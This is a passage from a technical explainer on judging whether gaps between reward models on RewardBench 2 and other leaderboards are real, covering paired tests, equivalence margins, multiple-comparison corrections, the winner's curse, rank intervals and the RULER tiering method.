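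This range of correlations is plausible. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the gain in precision from pairing implies a median correlation of about 0.53, with the middle half between roughly 0.38 and 0.64. The largest gap among the top four is 0.7 points, less than half the lowest threshold.

Item-level results could not make Gemini's 0.5-point lead over QRM significant. Gemini got 55.3% of the Precise Instruction Following items right and QRM got 37.2%, so exactly one of the two models must be right on at least 18.1% of those items. Combining the minimums calculated this way for every domain gives a standard error of at least 0.74 points for the gap, so a significant lead would have to be at least 1.5 points. By the same method, none of the other five differences among the top four models is significant either. The calculation treats partial credit as all-or-nothing, which should matter little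 because, according to the AIMS lab at Stanford, only about 2% of recorded results involve ties.

Further down the ranking, whether a gap is significant can depend on the correlation between the two models. The eighth model is 1.9 points behind Gemini, which would be significant at a correlation of 0.7 but not at 0.5. The ninth, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, is 3.3 points behind, which is significant even in an unpaired test. These thresholds apply to two models chosen in advance. Searching a ranking for significant gaps requires a stricter test (see the section on uncertainty in a ranking).

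The top score has since risen well above these four. *Skill-RM* reports 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 78.2 for the version based on Qwen3-8B. This 5.9-point gap is more than three unpaired standard errors, so it can be resolved without item-level results. The Qwen version's 1.5-point lead over the best older model that Liu and colleagues list is not resolved at correlations up to 0.7.

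A significant gap shows that one model matches the benchmark's labels more often, but those labels may be wrong in ways that favour it. As estimated earlier, unusually high agreement with wrong labels could give the Skywork Llama model a 4-point advantage over its peers. Reviewing the discordant items can reveal such an advantage, but a paired test can't, because it is computed as if the labels were correct.

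*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher overall score for its own method than for the Skywork Llama model. Judging that lead properly would require item-level results for both. The AIMS lab has released such results for 188 models on 1,824 of the 1,865 items, so anyone can run paired tests on those models. The release page does not show any paired tests.

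### "Not resolved" and "equal"

A non-significant gap means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a difference that matters. In the worked example, the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so A could be slightly worse than B or clearly better.

Two models can also have similar averages and very different strengths, as the domain scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and QRM-Gemma-2-27B show.

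| Domain | Gemini | QRM | Gap | Unpaired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 65.7 | 78.5 | −12.8 | 2.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 55.3 | 37.2 | +18.1 | 5.5 |
| Math | 81.1 | 69.9 | +11.2 | 4.5 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 95.8 | −4.9 | 1.7 |
| Focus | 86.7 | 95.4 | −8.7 | 1.8 |
| Ties | 83.4 | 83.2 | +0.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | 77.2 | 76.7 | +0.5 | 1.6 |

In five of the six domains, the gap is more than twice its standard error even without pairing. Someone who needs a reward model for factual questions has good reason to prefer QRM, regardless of how the two models rank on average.

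To show that two models are practically equal, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their gap lies entirely within the range from minus the margin to plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because this method amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range.

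In the worked example, the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, this interval does not show that A and B are equivalent, and McNemar's test did not show that they differ. With a margin of 2.5 points, they would count as equivalent. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could therefore get either result, so the margin has to be set in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds before testing for this reason.

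Showing that two models are equivalent within a given margin takes about as much data as detecting a difference of that size. If the models are equally accurate and 12% of items are discordant, showing with 80% power that their accuracies differ by less than 1 point takes about 10,300 items. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,600.

The right margin depends on the use. A team might accept a 2-point loss to use an 8B reward model instead of a 70B one, because scoring takes much less compute, but it has less reason to accept that loss when the models are the same size. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei et al., 2026) likewise lets the user set the margin and gives no universal default. It tests whether changes such as typos lower a single reward model's confidence in the chosen answer, and rejects the model if the drop is both statistically significant and larger than the margin.

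Their rule compares the estimated drop with the margin, but the estimate could exceed the margin by luck. To show that a difference is larger than the margin, the whole confidence interval should lie beyond it. Their test also uses the size of the gap between two answers' scores, which contains more information than a count of right answers. That works for comparing a model with itself, but two reward models can score on different scales, so a comparison between models should normally use accuracy.

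### A decision procedure

1. Before scoring anything, write down the two checkpoints, the score to compare (plain accuracy or macro-average), the version of the test, and the margin.

2. Estimate the share of discordant items from earlier results or a pilot, and calculate the smallest detectable gap. If it is larger than the margin, add items or accept that the comparison may be inconclusive.

3. Score both models on the same items with the same settings, and save the result for every item. As a check, score one model twice with different batch sizes. If the two runs differ by nearly as much as the two models do, fix the set-up first.

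4. Calculate the gap and its paired standard error, using the clustered or macro-averaged version where the benchmark requires it. With fewer than 25 discordant items, use the exact test.

5. If the labels are single votes or have a known error rate, collect new votes on every item where the models pick different answers, without telling annotators which model picked which. Then recalculate the gap. Plan this step in advance too, because relabelling only after a disappointing result gives one model a second chance.

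6. Compare the 95% interval with zero and the 90% interval with the margin.

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval extends past the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval excludes zero | Real difference, too small to matter | Real difference, possibly large enough to matter |
| 95% interval includes zero | Equivalent for this purpose | Not resolved |

7. If the result is "not resolved", choose on other grounds, such as cost, speed or the scores in the domains that matter most, or collect the number of new items that the sample-size formula gives and test on those.

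8. If the claim is about training recipes, repeat the comparison with several seeds for each.

9. Publish the number of items, both discordant counts, the gap and its standard error. For a macro-average, give the discordant counts for each domain, so that readers can rerun the test with a margin of their own.

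## Uncertainty in a ranking of many reward models

A paired test controls the error rate for two models chosen in advance. A reader who searches a leaderboard for meaningful gaps compares every model with every other, and 20 models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still show a significant difference in 9.5 pairs on average. These false positives tend to cluster, because a model that scores high by chance can beat several others at once, but about nine in ten such leaderboards would still contain at least one.

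### Correcting for many comparisons

Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to 5%. The evaluator sorts the 190 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Every pair before that point counts as resolved. The procedure is valid even though the tests share models and items.

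The correction lowers power. The first threshold is about 0.00026, so a gap must be 3.65 standard errors wide to be significant, instead of 1.96. If each model has a standard error of 1.1 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between two models also has a standard error of 1.1 points. The smallest significant gap then rises from 2.2 to 4.0 points, and detecting a given difference with 80% power takes about 2.6 times as many items.

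In the June 2025 ranking on RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 3.3 points ahead of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a significant difference if the comparison was planned in advance. But at a correlation of 0.5, the difference is not significant after Holm's correction for all 300 pairs among the 25 listed models.

Narrower questions cost less. Comparing one named model with 19 others takes 19 tests, and the first threshold is then 3.3 points.

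### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because models that were lucky with the test items and their labels are more likely to come first. If ten models are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 1.1 points, the top score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or 1.54 × 1.1 ≈ 1.7 points. The same arithmetic applies to the best of several seeds.

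The effect is smaller when the models answer the same items, because shared luck gives the winner no advantage. If every pair of models has a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r).

| Equally good models | Excess, independent errors | Excess, r = 0.5 | Excess, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

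Luck affects a ranking less when one model is far ahead. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and 500 tasks. When the models' true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's score is 1.25 points too high on average, and the worse model wins about 43% of the time. When the rates are 50% and 60%, the winner's score is less than 0.01 points too high on average.

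The top eight models in the June 2025 ranking are close enough for the winner's curse to matter. Their scores span 1.9 points, while the scores of eight equally good models with r = 0.5 would span 2.2 points on average. If the eight were equally good, the leader's score of 77.2 would be about 1.1 points too high.

When models have similar scores, a few labels can also change their ranking. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi searched for the votes that most influenced rankings of general language models. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, reversing three or deleting five was enough to change the top model. These were the most damaging votes they could find, so random errors would have far less effect. Across their datasets, making models swap places with confidence intervals that did not overlap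 took on average 13 times as many changes.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

Three methods from 2026 show the uncertainty in a full ranking. Their experiments used general language models, models for tabular data, and simulations, but no reward models.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, convert paired tests into a range of possible positions for each model. The evaluator tests one model against all the others, and applies Holm's correction separately to the tests for "better" and the tests for "worse", each at 2.5%. If position 1 is the best, then

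best possible position = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

worst possible position = number of models − number that are significantly worse

For example, if 2 of 20 models are significantly better than a given model and 11 are significantly worse, that model's interval is 3 to 9. The interval contains the model's true position with at least 95% probability, provided the model was chosen in advance. This guarantee does not cover the interval of a leader picked from the results.

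If five models tie for the best true score, each holds every position from 1 to 5, so a correct interval for its rank must contain all five. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the items, ranks the models again and takes the middle range of the resulting positions, often misses some. In simulations with ties, coverage was only 66% for bootstrap intervals and 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. Without ties, coverage was 98% for the bootstrap and almost 100% for pairwise tests, so the pairwise intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

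Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to Chatbot Arena votes on 45 language models. Their rank intervals matched the website's for about half the models and were wider for most of the others. Only the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank that no other model's interval included. The next seven models had slightly different intervals, which ran roughly from second to eighth.

The intervals depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 language models on 100 questions from each of the MMLU benchmark's 57 subjects, asking each question with 100 prompt wordings. When they treated each of the 570,000 combinations of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, to allow for new subjects, the intervals overlapped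 and three models could have been fourth. When they treated each prompt wording as one observation, the intervals were narrow again, so the choice of subjects matters more than the wording.

The same paper also tests whether a lead exceeds a margin, such as 2 points, so that a large benchmark does not give models different ranks when the gap between them is too small to matter.

### Prediction intervals for a new task

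A model's position can differ greatly between tasks even when every score is exact. The prediction intervals in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* estimate where a model would rank on a task not in the leaderboard.

The evaluator first calculates the model's rank interval on each task, then sorts the best possible positions from all the tasks into one list and the worst possible positions into another. The evaluator then drops the best values from the first list and the worst from the second. With 51 tasks and a 50% error rate for this step, the interval runs from the 13th value in the first list to the 39th in the second. The error rates of the two steps add up, so with 5% for the rank intervals and 50% for the cut, the guaranteed coverage is 45%.

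Neuhof and Benjamini used these settings on TabArena, which compares 44 models for tabular data on 51 datasets. The leaderboard's usual rating placed one nearest-neighbour model above five others, but the model's prediction interval was near the bottom of the ranking because it ranked among the worst on many datasets. On MMLU, they calculated the intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. Average coverage was at least 45% for every model.

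More items per task make rank intervals narrower, but prediction intervals stay wide if a model really does well on some tasks and badly on others. A wide interval can also hide which kinds of task a model ranks consistently on. Two models in TabArena had identical prediction intervals, but one's rank was more stable on regression tasks and the other's on multiclass classification tasks.

The method is a poor fit for RewardBench 2, which has only six domains. An evaluator who allows a 5% error rate for the rank intervals can guarantee at most about 66% coverage. The prediction interval would then run from the model's best possible position in any domain to its worst. The guarantee also assumes that the domains are a random sample from the tasks of interest, but Ai2 chose them. A benchmark with dozens of subsets would suit the method better.

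### The RULER report

Xu and colleagues call their method the Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). It uses one bootstrap to correct the scores and describe the uncertainty in the positions:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per item and one column per model.

2. Draw a sample of m whole rows with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down and N is the number of items. For 500 items, m is 268.

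3. Rank the models on this sample. For each position, record how far the model's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark.

4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The average excess at each position, multiplied by √(m/N), is the score adjustment for that position.

5. Calculate how often each model takes each position. These are the rank probabilities, and the middle 80% of them gives the model's rank interval.

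6. Go down the leaderboard and put models in the same tier as long as all their intervals share at least one position. When a model's interval breaks this rule, start a new tier with it.

The samples are smaller than the benchmark because a full-size bootstrap treats chance gaps between equally good models as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so those gaps matter less. In a simulation with known true scores, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. RULER reduced this error to 0.21 points, while a full-size bootstrap reduced it to 0.46.

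Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks of general language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 leaderboard entries, two systems tied for first at 79.2%. The adjustment lowered both scores to 78.3%. Their probabilities of ranking first were 30.5% and 29.0%, close to the third system's 26.4%, and the top tier contained 13 systems. During 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment.

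Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest adjustment was on a test with only 50 tasks. The top tier contained several models on 12 of the benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues also split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. The method can overcorrect. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracts about 0.18 points from a score that has almost no excess to remove.

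The tiers are more sensitive to the settings than the score adjustment is. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 models to 29 if the intervals contain 99% of the rank probability instead of 80%. It shrinks to four if the bootstrap treats tasks from the same code repository as a cluster, a change that barely affected the score adjustment.

| Method | What it estimates | Main limitation |
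|---|---|---|
| Rank interval | Positions compatible with the data for one model, on items like those tested | Often wider than necessary, and no guarantee for a model picked after ranking |
| Prediction interval | Position on a new task of the same kind | Needs many tasks and assumes they are a random sample |
| RULER | Excess in the score at each position, and how often each model would take each position | Can overcorrect, and the tiers depend on the interval level |

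To use RULER on RewardBench 2, an evaluator would need to resample within each domain, as they would for a single model's average, and then rank the models by their macro-averages.

### Tiers for eleven reward models

The table below combines rank intervals from pairwise tests with RULER's rule for tiers. It covers the 11 scoring models from developers outside Ai2 in the RewardBench 2 ranking by Malik and colleagues, and leaves out the language model judges. The standard error of every gap is approximated as 1.1 points.

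| Tier | Reward model | Score | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 1–4 |
| 1 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 1–5 |
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1–6 |
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 1–7 |
| 1 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 1–8 |
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 3–9 |
| 1 | LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 72.5 | 4–9 |
| 2 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.7 | 5–9 |
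| 2 | QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 70.7 | 6–10 |
| 3 | GRM-Llama3-8B | 67.7 | 10–11 |
| 3 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 66.5 | 10–11 |

Two models in the same tier can differ significantly. QRM-Gemma-2-27B leads LDL-Reward by 4.2 points, or 3.8 standard errors, yet both are in tier 1 because either could rank fourth. LDL-Reward leads the first model in tier 2 by only 0.8 points, which is not a significant difference. The intervals are therefore more informative than the tiers, but anyone choosing between two models should test that pair directly.

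The tiers also depend on the assumed standard error, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between models. The first tier would have six models if the correlation were 0.7 and nine if it were 0.3. Item-level results would remove the need for this assumption.

### How weighting changes the order

The order would depend on how the benchmark combines domain scores even if those scores were measured perfectly. This table shows the ranking of all 25 models that Malik and colleagues list, including the judges, recalculated with four sets of weights.

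| Weights | Leader | Position of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Six domains equally (official) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.2 | 1 |
| Every item equally | QRM-Gemma-2-27B, 83.0 | 11 |
| Five domains equally, without Precise Instruction Following | QRM-Gemma-2-27B, 84.6 | 7 |
| Five domains equally, without Ties | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77.0 | 2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the official ranking largely because it scores 55.3 on Precise Instruction Following, where most of the others score around 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks seventh, but it would rank first without the Ties domain, where its score of 67.2 is well below those of the other top models.

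None of these weightings is correct for every purpose. Weighting domains equally treats all six skills as equally important, while weighting items equally gives more weight to domains where more prompts survived filtering. A team that trains a model to answer factual questions could reasonably give most of the weight to Factuality. It should set the weights before looking at the results, because trying several and keeping the most favorable one also selects for luck.

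Some comparisons hold however the domains are weighted. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores at least as high as ArmoRM in all six domains, so no weighting can put ArmoRM ahead.

### Whether a resolved gap matters in use

Best-of-N sampling is the use most similar to RewardBench 2, because in both the reward model picks one of several finished answers. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results across 113 reward models.

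Benchmark scores can have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results across a wide range of models and still poorly predict which of two models with similar scores will do better. Suppose the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 8 points across models, and both sets of results are roughly normal. A model with a 1-point lead on the benchmark would then have the better best-of-N result only 56% of the time, rising to 78% for a 5-point lead and 94% for a 10-point lead. Some of the exceptions come from noise in the best-of-N results, so the benchmark may predict true performance slightly better than these percentages.

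Even a large gap in benchmark scores may make little difference in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results when their base model matched the language model being trained. That 18.7-point gap is about 17 standard errors, so a significance test would easily detect it. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out poor reward models, then compare a few suitable candidates in short training runs.

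The best metric also depends on the goal. For PPE, Frick and colleagues used several reward models to train versions of the same language model, then collected Chatbot Arena votes on the trained models. Accuracy on human votes predicted the trained models' Arena performance better than the correctness metrics did, and a reward model's performance in its weakest categories was more informative than its average. Because the comparison covered many metrics but only a few reward models, the winner's curse applies here too, and the metric with the highest correlation will probably predict less well on a new set of reward models.
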